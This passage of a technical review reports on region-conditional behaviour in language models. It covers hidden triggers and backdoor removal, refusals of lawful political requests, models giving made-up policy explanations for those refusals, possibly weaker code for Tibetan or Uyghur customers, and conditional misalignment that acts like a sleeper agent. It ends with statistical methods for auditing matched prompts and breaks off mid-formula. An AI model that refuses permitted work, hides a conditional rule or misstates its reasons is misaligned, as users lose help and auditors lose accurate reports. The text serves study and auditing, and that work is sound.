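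Kim and colleagues found that removing a condition can also damage ordinary refusals. They compared a model's activations with and without a trigger to find the direction in which the trigger pushed them. This direction overlapped with the directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests, even for a backdoor whose only effect was to insult the user. Deleting the trigger's direction stopped the backdoor in most tests, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 percentage points. Their improved method, which protects four refusal directions during the edit, reduced the rise to about 6 points.

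Retraining the model to answer normally despite the trigger was more effective against the refusal backdoors, which then worked in 0.5% of tests. But harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 points. A company that retrained a model to stop refusing in country A could therefore make it more likely, in every country, to answer harmful requests such as how to make a bomb.

Training unrelated to backdoors has less predictable effects. In Kim and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ordinary examples left triggers working 65% to 69% of the time on average, with large differences between backdoors. The conditional behaviours that Li and colleagues installed mostly survived ordinary instruction training, but training on computer code weakened some of them. The refusal rule was especially sensitive in certain models, whereas Kim and colleagues found refusals hard to remove. The two teams used different triggers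 and training data, so the type of response may only partly explain how well a behaviour survives. A business that downloads a model and fine-tunes it for programming could lose a declared rule without noticing.

None of these studies put a declared regional rule and a hidden one into the same model and tried to remove only the hidden one. The result would probably depend on what the model learned from the corrections. If the company retrained it on balanced answers about the candidate, the model might learn to include unfavourable facts, and then it would keep the poll rule. It might instead learn to ignore the country line, and then it would lose the poll rule and perhaps also stop giving the right emergency telephone number.

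Researchers could test this by training both rules into one model, along with ordinary local facts. They would clean one copy using only corrected answers about the candidate, and another using those answers plus reminders of the poll rule and the local facts. They would then test all three behaviours in both countries. Until then, a company that cleans a model should retest the model's declared rules, because cleaning may have changed them. Keeping the poll rule in a filter outside the model would avoid much of the problem.

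### Do planted triggers leave a distinctive mark?

The studies of Gaperon offer limited support for the idea that a hidden trigger leaves a distinctive mark in the model. Probes for ordinary French did not detect the trigger's signal in the middle layers, so the model was not just treating the trigger as French text. Near the output, though, the model used the same components for the trigger and for ordinary French. A detector that looks for a separate malicious component could therefore miss the backdoor, and deleting the shared components could damage the model's normal French.

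*LLM Forensics* reports the most promising candidate for a general mark of planted triggers. In 13 of 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, at least one feature responded strongly to both the French and the German trigger. The comparison texts were translation requests and ordinary documents, not other Latin phrases, so such a feature might represent either "a planted trigger is present" or "strange Latin words". The 1-billion-parameter model had no such shared features.

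Gaperon's developers also announced their triggers when they described the models, so these experiments cannot isolate any effect of concealment.

A backdoor that depends on a country may leave even less trace. A model has to learn that three Latin words together form a signal, but it already represents countries and languages because it needs them to answer ordinary questions. A hidden rule and a declared rule for country A could both use these representations, and if both withheld information, they could also share the mechanism for refusing. This is an inference from the language and refusal experiments, and none of these studies compared the two kinds of regional rule directly. If it is right, internal inspection will be better at finding odd phrases than at distinguishing a hidden regional rule from a declared one.

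## When a regional restriction spreads to other places and tasks

Laws usually restrict people in a particular place. A model trained to follow such a law may instead react to any mention of the place, even when the user lives abroad or wants help with something unrelated to politics. Its behaviour then depends on an undeclared condition, although nobody attacked the model.

In the running example, suppose a user in country B asks for polls on country A's election the day before the vote. The declaration restricts only users in country A, so the assistant should give the figures. If it withholds them, it has learned to respond to the country in the question instead of the user's country. An auditor who compared users in A and B would see the same refusal twice and might miss the problem. To find it, the auditor would have to keep the user in country B and change the country in the question.

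### Refusals that follow the country in the question

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether ten commercial models would criticise governments and leaders in ten places. In Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, the authorities actively enforce laws against such criticism. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

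Two of the prompts asked for critical material. One mentioned a protest in the place and requested a flyer criticising a leader or institution, and the other requested a satirical limerick. The Board sent each request five times, in English, from an Australian network address, with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off. On average, the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. The average hides large differences between models, as the rates for eight of them show:

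| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a government or leader, the models declined 41% of the time, both for restrictive countries and for the other group of places. They also refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence, wherever the target was.

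The opinions themselves did differ. Models were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than a permissive one, often citing the danger. Of 232 such answers about restrictive places, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 about permissive places. DeepSeek-V3 was more partisan, and all 60 of its clear answers about China's leaders and institutions favoured them.

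Some of the general policies that models cited for their refusals do not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it made every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III. When users asked about Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Gemini 3 Pro told them that it could not criticise heads of state, yet it made all five flyers against Erdoğan. A user who saw only one of these refusals would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

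The Board could not identify the cause, and the two groups of countries differ in much more than their speech laws. Those laws also do not predict every result. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries.

The models also probably had no information that the requests came from Australia, because the Board's prompts did not give the user's location. A request that begins by mentioning a protest in Thailand may even suggest that the user is in Thailand. The results show that an Australian would receive these refusals, but not whether a model would still refuse if its system prompt said the user was in Australia.

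### The same request with a different country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, dealt with some of these problems by changing only the place in each request. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as the minimum wage and election procedures. Each request had a version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. All the activities were lawful and peaceful.

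The September 2026 study covered ten models, with these refusal rates for requests in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from American developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined to help and pointed the user to official channels. The similar results for foreign and invented places show that naming a place did not by itself cause the refusals.

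Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise other people around an issue, compared with 32.6% of requests to research or write alone about the same issue. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people even when the activity supported the government. For activities with no political content, such as a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points.

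Research on Chinese social media has found a similar pattern, in which censors remove calls for collective action more readily than criticism. But the models' restriction was broader, since they also refused 42% of requests to write criticism of the government that involved no organising. Misclassification does not explain these refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of answering them, three did so without refusing and correctly labelled such criticism as involving no mobilisation 95.2% of the time.

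This is stronger evidence than the Board's comparison that the country in the question can change a model's behaviour, but it does not establish why the behaviour changes. Organising a protest is more dangerous in Beijing than in Lyon, so a model trained to protect users might refuse the Beijing request even if the wording is otherwise the same. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals, so some of the effect may come from outside the model's weights.

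Their broader comparison of Chinese and American models was inconclusive. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But with only eight models, 24% of the possible ways to shuffle the country labels gave a difference at least that large, and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini removed the difference. An auditor therefore learns more by changing the country within one model's prompts than by comparing the average refusal rates of two groups of models.

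Other tests suggest that restrictions on China-related topics are common but far from universal. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. For ten of the models, compliance on these claims was less than 10 percentage points below compliance on other harmless political claims.

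*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models from 28 developers with 32 sensitive questions and 32 parallel ones. Refusals specific to Chinese politics were concentrated in models from Chinese developers. Chinese models declined even the neutral question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", which suggests a rule about the topic. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused more as the wording became more provocative, which looks more like general caution.

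### DeepSeek-R1 and the effect of thirty examples

R1's restrictions are present in every copy of its weights and cover a wide range of subjects. In 2025, Naseh and colleagues tested the model on 96 subjects that are sensitive in China, with 30 questions on each. For 66 of the subjects, R1 gave no real answer to any question.

They then checked whether the restriction had passed to six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, a process called distillation. The smaller models restricted only 0.15% to 0.30% of about 10,000 prompts that R1 had restricted. A model can therefore be trained on another model's answers without acquiring its restrictions, provided that the training data contains few restricted answers.

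A few restricted answers in the training data can be enough to spread a restriction to another model. Naseh and colleagues distilled a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples and added 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan. The new model restricted its answers to 191 of 200 Taiwan questions that were not in its training data. It also restricted more of its answers on other sensitive Chinese subjects, although every added example was about Taiwan.

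R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it leaves the reasoning blank when it gives a restricted answer. After training on such answers, the new model also began to skip its reasoning on some questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its answers were not necessarily wrong, and its scores on three mathematics and science benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the skipped reasoning.

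This is the clearest evidence that a restriction can spread by accident, because Naseh and colleagues controlled the training. They chose the examples about Taiwan and did not ask the model to change how it answered chemistry questions. As with the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without near misses, the examples did not show where the restriction should stop.

### Restrictions in different languages

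A restriction may be weaker in another language or just harder to recognise. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The gap in open refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. But the share of political answers that avoided the request without refusing it rose from 2% to 23%. Such an answer might recommend an official channel or add so many qualifications that it gave little help. Counting only open refusals would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

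*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that six of eight models that answered factual questions in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. Naseh and colleagues translated prompts that R1 had restricted in English. R1 restricted 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Because the prompts were selected for being restricted in English, these figures cannot show that English is the most restricted language.

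In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) argues that Chinese developers deliberately train models to promote China's position on Taiwan to English speakers. DeepSeek Chat passed five of Ko's ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and only one in English. The other two models Ko cites for this pattern differed by only one question each, which is weak evidence of intent. Ko also says that 15 of 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but the results show that four passed the same questions in both. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and scored the answers personally, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases. The scoring required models to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, so it measured agreement with one side of a political dispute as well as consistency.

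### Less secure code for politically sensitive customers

A restriction on political speech could also affect work with no political content. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure software when its system prompt mentioned certain groups or places. CrowdStrike is an American company that sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about risky software.

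Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks, such as connecting to a database or handling passwords, and combined them with 121 versions of the system prompt. The plain version described R1 as a helpful assistant that generates code. Others said that the code was for a particular kind of organisation, such as a bank, or for one based in Tibet or run by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whom China has detained in large numbers. None of these added details was relevant to the coding task. The researchers sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

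A second AI model graded the security of each program from 1 to 5. To check the grader, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 programs by hand. The grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With the plain prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports a baseline of 16% for a Western open-source model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

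In one example, R1 wrote secure code for handling PayPal payments. When the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords and keys directly into the program and read users' data in an unsafe way. It still described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In another test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group with an administrator page that anyone could open without logging in. A similar website for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

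R1 also refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, while Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 often planned the program in detail in its written reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the original weights without any outside filter, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

The refusals are stronger evidence of a conditional policy than the flawed code. The model refused nearly half of all requests for one group, while other models refused almost none, which is difficult to explain by chance. The increase in vulnerable code is much smaller. Each version of the prompt had 250 requests, so the rise for Tibet amounts to about 20 extra insecure programs if every request produced code. With 121 versions, a few would have unusually high rates by chance. CrowdStrike says several of the increases were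 statistically significant, but does not say whether it corrected for testing so many versions.

CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association may then have affected the code it wrote. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for particular groups, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

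### Attempts to check the coding result

One failed attempt to reproduce the study weakens confidence in the original result but doesn't disprove it. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes several variations of the tasks and the grading, none of which showed the effect. One prompt placed R1 at a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology. But in one of these experiments, the grader rated about 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable before any political term was added, which left little room for an increase. CrowdStrike had not published all the details of its method, and gersonkroiz warns that the replication's own design may have caused the failure.

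Ordinary details about a customer don't seem to make code less secure. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested part of the possible explanation that any unusual detail in a prompt, political or not, affects the code. The study gave six models coding tasks for settings such as hospitals, banks and nuclear plants. Automated scanners found vulnerabilities in 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from prompts that described an industry, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the study used no politically sensitive terms, and R1 produced code for only 43% of its prompts.

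The three projects also disagree about how often R1 writes insecure code in the first place:

| Test | Programs from R1 rated insecure |
|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, all prompts | 1.8% |
| CrowdStrike, no added details | 19% |
| gersonkroiz, no added details | About 85% |

The tasks and graders must account for much of this difference. Graders can miss many vulnerabilities. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked 90 programs, from several models, in categories where the scanners had found nothing, 24 were vulnerable. A convincing replication would need to use CrowdStrike's tasks and grading instructions, and have people check programs from both the plain and the political prompts.

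CrowdStrike's explanation is also hard to reconcile with results from a distilled version of R1 with 70 billion parameters. CrowdStrike reports that this model often showed the effect on code even more strongly than R1, but Naseh and colleagues found that it restricted only 0.15% of the political prompts. If political training caused the flawed code, distillation must have preserved the negative associations while removing almost all of the restrictions, which is possible but hasn't been shown.

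CrowdStrike suggests that newer models could have similar problems, but there appear to be few or no published tests of these political terms on current coding models. Restrictions can also interrupt other kinds of work. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent was summarising research on R1's censorship when its reply broke off mid-sentence. A message in Chinese followed, saying that it could not answer for the time being and suggesting a change of topic. The system recorded "An unknown error occurred". A company relying on such an agent might spend hours looking for a software fault.

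### Conditional misalignment

CrowdStrike's explanation draws on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many other situations. For example, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis. CrowdStrike proposes the reverse effect, in which political training leads to insecure code.

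Several methods can reduce emergent misalignment, but *Conditional misalignment* shows that they can eliminate the bad behaviour in ordinary tests while leaving it in place for prompts that resemble the harmful training data. The resulting model is much like a sleeper agent with an unintended trigger.

One remedy is to mix the harmful examples with a larger number of good ones, but the model can still behave badly when a prompt resembles the harmful examples. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model learned to behave badly when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea, even if the question had nothing to do with cooking. It never gave a harmful or malicious answer when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful or malicious when the user was bored on a fishing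 trip.

The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed 20% insecure code with 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the system prompt included a harmless instruction to format answers as Python code, 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned.

A developer can also train the model on good examples afterwards. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a version of GPT-4o first trained only on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, still low but about ten times the rate without it. This worked much better than mixing the data, but the model still gave misaligned answers more often under a condition that an ordinary test would probably miss.

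The third remedy is inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the unwanted behaviour look like what the user wanted, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as the training data.

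The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most versions of the model then rarely or never gave the name Hitler without a system prompt, but gave it almost every time with the training instruction. Some also gave it after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction produced a much narrower trigger.

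A country name could become a trigger in the same way. Suppose a careless contractor supplies the company's training data for country A, with many misleading answers, while the data for other countries is good. The assistant might do well on general tests but mislead users whenever the system prompt names country A, even on subjects the contractor never covered. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments used a country as the cue.

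It does suggest that after correcting a rule like the one about the candidate, a company should repeat its tests on several unrelated subjects with country A in the system prompt. Retraining the assistant on good answers that do not mention country A might remove the slant from general tests but leave it in place for users in country A.

### Deliberate restriction, skewed data or over-generalisation?

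A model may restrict a subject because its developer deliberately trained it to, because it absorbed a slant from its training data, or because it applied a lesson too widely. These explanations can all be true of the same model, but some fit particular findings better than others.

Deliberate training is the most likely explanation for R1's answers on Chinese politics. China's rules encourage it, and R1's restricted answers nearly always follow the same pattern, a standard positive statement with no reasoning before it. A model would be unlikely to pick up such a regular pattern from ordinary text. The behaviour is also much rarer in DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 restricted 13.4% of the prompts that R1 restricted. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Naseh and colleagues chose the prompts based on how R1 responded to them,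 but it is consistent with a restriction that DeepSeek strengthened in later training.

The law is a weaker explanation for the American models' refusals, because Chinese rules on public AI services in mainland China do not oblige an American company to refuse a user in Australia. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests to criticise restrictive governments and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, which also counts against a single Google policy as the explanation. Google could have set different rules for the two models, but differences in how it trained them seem more likely.

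Skewed training data could explain some of the subtler differences. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, which found state-controlled media in the data used to train language models. Exposure to this material made models give more favourable descriptions of the institutions and leaders it promotes. Data could also explain why Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, since writing about criticism of the Thai king often mentions it. A model might learn to connect the two without anyone telling it to enforce the law.

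But training data alone does not explain why some models refuse and others don't. The large developers train their models on much of the same public text, yet Grok 4 Fast made every flyer and limerick the Board requested. The Board suggests that weak associations from training data may explain some of the differences it saw, and that later training probably explains the more consistent ones.

Over-generalisation from safety training fits the American models best. Developers teach models to avoid putting people in danger, and political organising is dangerous in some countries. A model could extend this caution from a dissident in Beijing, who might face arrest, to an Australian student who wants a flyer for a march in Brisbane. The frequent mentions of risk in the Board's results support this account, although a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of what caused its answer.

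A precautionary policy would produce similar behaviour. A Chinese developer that faces penalties for allowing forbidden content, and none for refusing too much, has a reason to restrict more than the law requires. Liu and colleagues say they cannot distinguish the effects of such a policy from the spread of safety training or the influence of the data using their results.

Sabotage is the least convincing explanation for the insecure code. Someone who wanted to harm Tibetan organisations would probably want a more reliable effect than a rise from 19% to 27%. The experiments on Taiwan and conditional misalignment make over-generalisation plausible, but they did not test whether political training makes code less secure. Chance and grader errors also remain possible until someone reproduces CrowdStrike's result.

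Researchers could test the link by training one copy of a model to restrict political answers about an invented country and another copy to give full answers about it. Both copies would then write code for customers in that country and elsewhere. If only the first copy wrote less secure code for the invented country, the political training would be the cause. Using an invented country would rule out anything the model had already learned about a real one as an explanation.

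The developer of a released model could provide copies saved before and after each stage of training. If a restriction appeared only after post-training, the pretraining data could not fully explain it. An auditor would still need the training examples and the instructions given to the people who wrote them to learn whether the developer intended the restriction.

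## Testing behaviour with matched prompts from different regions

An auditor can find a regional difference without knowing what caused it. The usual method is to send matched prompts, which are identical except for the region signal. In the running example, the auditor asks about the candidate's record as a user in country A and again as a user in country B, then compares the answers. Answers vary even when the region stays the same, so the auditor has to repeat each prompt and check whether the answers differ between countries by more than chance would explain, and by more than the declaration permits.

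### The basic test

Let *x* be a request, and let *r* and *r′* be two region signals, such as "the user is in country A" and "the user is in country B". The distance between the two distributions of answers is

$$
d(x) = \Delta\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, r),\; p_\theta(y \mid x, r')\big)
$$

where Δ is a measure that is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. As before, *D* is the set of requests for which the company has declared a change. For a request inside *D*, the declared change should appear. For a request outside *D*, the distance should satisfy *d*(*x*) ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance. A tolerance of zero would be too strict, since a harmless difference in spelling would then count as a failure.

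A large distance inside *D* shows that the answers changed, but not that they changed as declared. For the poll rule, the auditor has to check that each answer contains no poll figures and tells the user so. If the assistant does both in all of 59 independent tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it does so at least 95% of the time. An assistant that succeeded only 95% of the time would pass all 59 tests with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

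A test outside *D* that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the difference is small, because the test may have used too few prompts to detect it.

### What to compare

One option is to compare the full text of the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind to check whether companies that host a model are serving the version their customers expect. It works equally well for two countries. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The distance is

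$$
\bar{k}_{AA} + \bar{k}_{BB} - 2\,\bar{k}_{AB}
$$

where the first two terms are the average number of matches between two answers from the same country, and the last uses one answer from each. If the country makes no difference, the result should be close to zero. To find out how far it strays from zero by chance, the auditor shuffles the country labels many times and recalculates it.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights or watermarked answers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released.

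A test this sensitive would also detect harmless regional differences. Models often mention the user's country for no reason, so almost any two countries would fail a test for identical text. A score for one behaviour is easier to interpret. The auditor could list five well-documented unfavourable facts about the candidate and score each answer by the share it includes. An average of 0.8 in country B and 0.2 in country A would mean that the model leaves out far more of these facts in country A. However, a score misses anything the auditor did not think to measure, so it makes sense to compare the full text of the answers first and then score the differences that turn up.

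The graders should not know which country an answer came from. When Wang and Suresh labelled answers about public services, they hid the models' names and shuffled the answers. They used a human annotator because an AI grader might have its own assumptions about which country's institutions are normal. An auditor of regional rules would also have to hide place names wherever this would not remove the evidence.

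An auditor testing an agent needs to compare its actions as well as its text, because the agent could write the same message in both countries but transfer money in only one. The auditor can give the agent identical copies of simulated files, email and bank accounts, change only the region signal, and compare the copies afterwards. The final state is usually easier to compare than the sequence of actions, because the order of harmless steps varies from run to run. The auditor still needs a log of every action, since some actions, such as reading a private file, don't change the final state. For the agent that deleted security keys when the user was in Reykjavik, the auditor could score each run 1 if the agent deleted the keys and 0 if it didn't. The average score would then differ by almost 1 between Reykjavik and any other city.

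### Controls for random variation

In the simplest control, the auditor sends the same prompts from country B twice and measures the distance between the two sets of answers. Any difference between them can only come from chance or a fault in the set-up.

Differences between servers can look like regional rules. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which used the same kind of test as Gao's group, reports that two copies of the same model can give noticeably different answers even when a reputable company hosts them, and that this can produce false test results. Some of the hosted Llama models in the 2024 tests were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. If a company serves countries A and B from different data centres, the auditor should ask to send both countries' requests through the same one. Mixing the two countries' requests in random order also helps,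 because an update during the audit then affects both.

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can use a test that needs fewer answers from the service. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues, which draws one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the copy. The test then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the copy's answers. If the service runs the same model in the same way, every rank is equally likely.

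Leaving the location out is a less neutral control than it seems. Col and Chan replaced the country with the word "Unknown" and counted how often Llama 3.1-8B still put a reference to the supplied location into its answers:

| Location given to the model | Answers with a location reference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04% |
| "Unknown" in a user profile | 0.48% |
| "Unknown" in the system prompt | 2.23% |
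| "Unknown" in both | 2.86% |
| A real country in both | 31.7% |

Some answers treated the placeholder as a real place, with phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". Including a slot for the location therefore changes the output by itself. An auditor who compared country A with no location would mix this effect with the effect of the country. Another country is a better control, and several are better still, because the reaction also varies by region. All five models in the study reacted most strongly to countries in Oceania, so a difference between country A and Fiji might be due to Fiji rather than country A.

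Language is harder to control because a translated prompt is never exactly the same request, even if a bilingual researcher has checked its meaning, as one did in Wang and Suresh's study. An auditor could estimate how much the wording matters by comparing the model's responses to two independent translations into the same language.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a coding assistant writes vulnerable programs for 19% of prompts, the baseline that CrowdStrike measured for R1. The auditor wants to detect a rise of half, to 28.5%, when the system prompt names country A. The usual standards are 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and 80% power. The number of prompts needed in each group is

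$$
n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}
$$

where *p₁* is 0.19, *p₂* is 0.285 and *p̄* is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. The top of the fraction is about 2.83 and the bottom is about 0.009, so the auditor needs about 314 prompts per group.

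Small changes to the question alter this number considerably:

| What the auditor wants to do | Prompts per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 19% to 28.5% | 314 |
| Detect a rise from 19% to 27.2%, the largest that CrowdStrike quoted for R1 | 414 |
| Detect a rise from 19% to 28.5% with a grader that is right 91% of the time | 526 |
| Detect a rise from 19% to 28.5% while correcting for 121 comparisons | 766 |
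| Show that two rates of 19% differ by less than 5 percentage points | 1,055 |

The third row assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on safe and vulnerable code. Such mistakes shrink the measured gap between the two groups, so a real gap of 9.5 points appears as 7.8.

The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, which repeats of the same prompt are not. CrowdStrike sent 50 tasks five times each, making 250 requests for each version of its system prompt. If the correlation between repeats of the same task were 0.5, those 250 requests would carry about as much information as 83 independent ones.

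Matching can recover much of the lost precision, because each prompt serves as its own comparison. Suppose 12% of prompts produce vulnerable code only for country A, 2.5% produce it only for country B, and the rest give the same result in both. The overall rates are still 28.5% and 19%, but the auditor now needs only about 124 pairs. Pairs with the same result in both countries don't affect the comparison, which leaves about 15 prompts that produce vulnerable code only for country A and 3 that produce it only for country B. If the country made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

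If nothing is wrong, testing 121 configurations at the 5% level gives about six false alarms, and almost certainly at least one. The auditor can require stronger evidence from each test, which raises the number of prompts to 766 per group, or treat the first results as provisional and retest each flagged configuration on new prompts. Of six false alarms, only 0.3 on average would recur in a second test at the same level.

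### Stopping early and setting a tolerance

Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant also produces too many false alarms. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that avoids this by working like a series of bets. It is designed to compare an old version of a model with a new one, but an auditor could use it to compare a model's responses to prompts from different countries.

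An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets, prompt after prompt, that the two countries' scores differ. After prompt *t*, the gambler's wealth is

$$
W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_A) - \phi(b_B)}{e^{\varepsilon}}
$$

Here *b_A* and *b_B* are the scores of the two answers, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how the countries' scores differ. Dividing by *e*^ε offsets the difference the auditor has agreed to tolerate. If the true difference is within that tolerance, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop whenever the wealth reaches 20 and still keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If φ gained a steady advantage of 0.1 per prompt and ε were 0.0038, the wealth would reach 20 after 33 prompts.

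In experiments on toxic language, the test detected almost 80% of the most subtly altered versions of Llama 3 8B, using up to 2,000 answers. When it compared the original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Richter and colleagues measured the distance of 0.0038 when they changed only the settings that control the randomness of the model's answers. For a test of translation quality, they used a tolerance of 0.0072, the effect of adding a few worked examples to the prompt. In a regional audit, the tolerance could come from the distance between the answers for countries B and C, which have no special rules. Country A's answers could then differ from country B's by up to that distance, which leaves room for ordinary local detail.

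A serious weakness of setting a tolerance on the average is that it can miss rare changes. If a hidden rule completely changed the answer to 1 prompt in 10,000, it would move the average distance by at most 0.0001, far below either tolerance. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. An auditor can reduce this problem by testing each topic separately, but this brings back the problem of many comparisons.

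### Conditions with several parts

The poll rule's condition has three parts, so changing one thing at a time would reveal the rule only if the other two parts happened to be in place already.

Suppose the auditor varies the user's country, the time before the vote, the kind of request and the language, with three values of each. That gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A carefully chosen set of nine includes every pair of values from any two of these variables, and the auditor can compare each of the nine with the same request from a country that has no special rules. One of the nine must combine country A with a question about the candidate, so the set would trigger the candidate rule, which has only those two conditions. But the nine tests cover only 9 of the 27 combinations of country, time and request, so they would have a one-in-three chance of including the one that triggers the poll rule.

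Region signals can also interact. When Col and Chan put the user's country in a profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 16.0% of answers to questions unrelated to place. The figure was 3.8% with the country in the system prompt and 11.1% with it in both, which is lower than with the profile alone. An auditor therefore can't predict the effect of a combination from separate tests, and should include the combination that the real service uses.

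### Conditions that random prompts rarely meet

If an auditor sends *n* random prompts and finds no deviation, the true rate of deviations could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, found by solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate *q*. With 30,250 prompts, the number CrowdStrike sent to each model, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. This limit applies only to the population of prompts the auditor sampled from, so an auditor who sampled prompts about cooking and homework would learn little about the model's behaviour on elections.

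A service that altered 1 in 10,000 answers could still pass such an audit, but at 100 million requests a day it would give 10,000 altered answers daily.

A hidden rule can easily be rarer than that. Suppose 1 request in 200 comes from country A, and 1 request in 5,000 concerns the candidate. If the two are independent, a random request meets both conditions once in a million times. The chance that 30,250 random prompts include even one is

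$$
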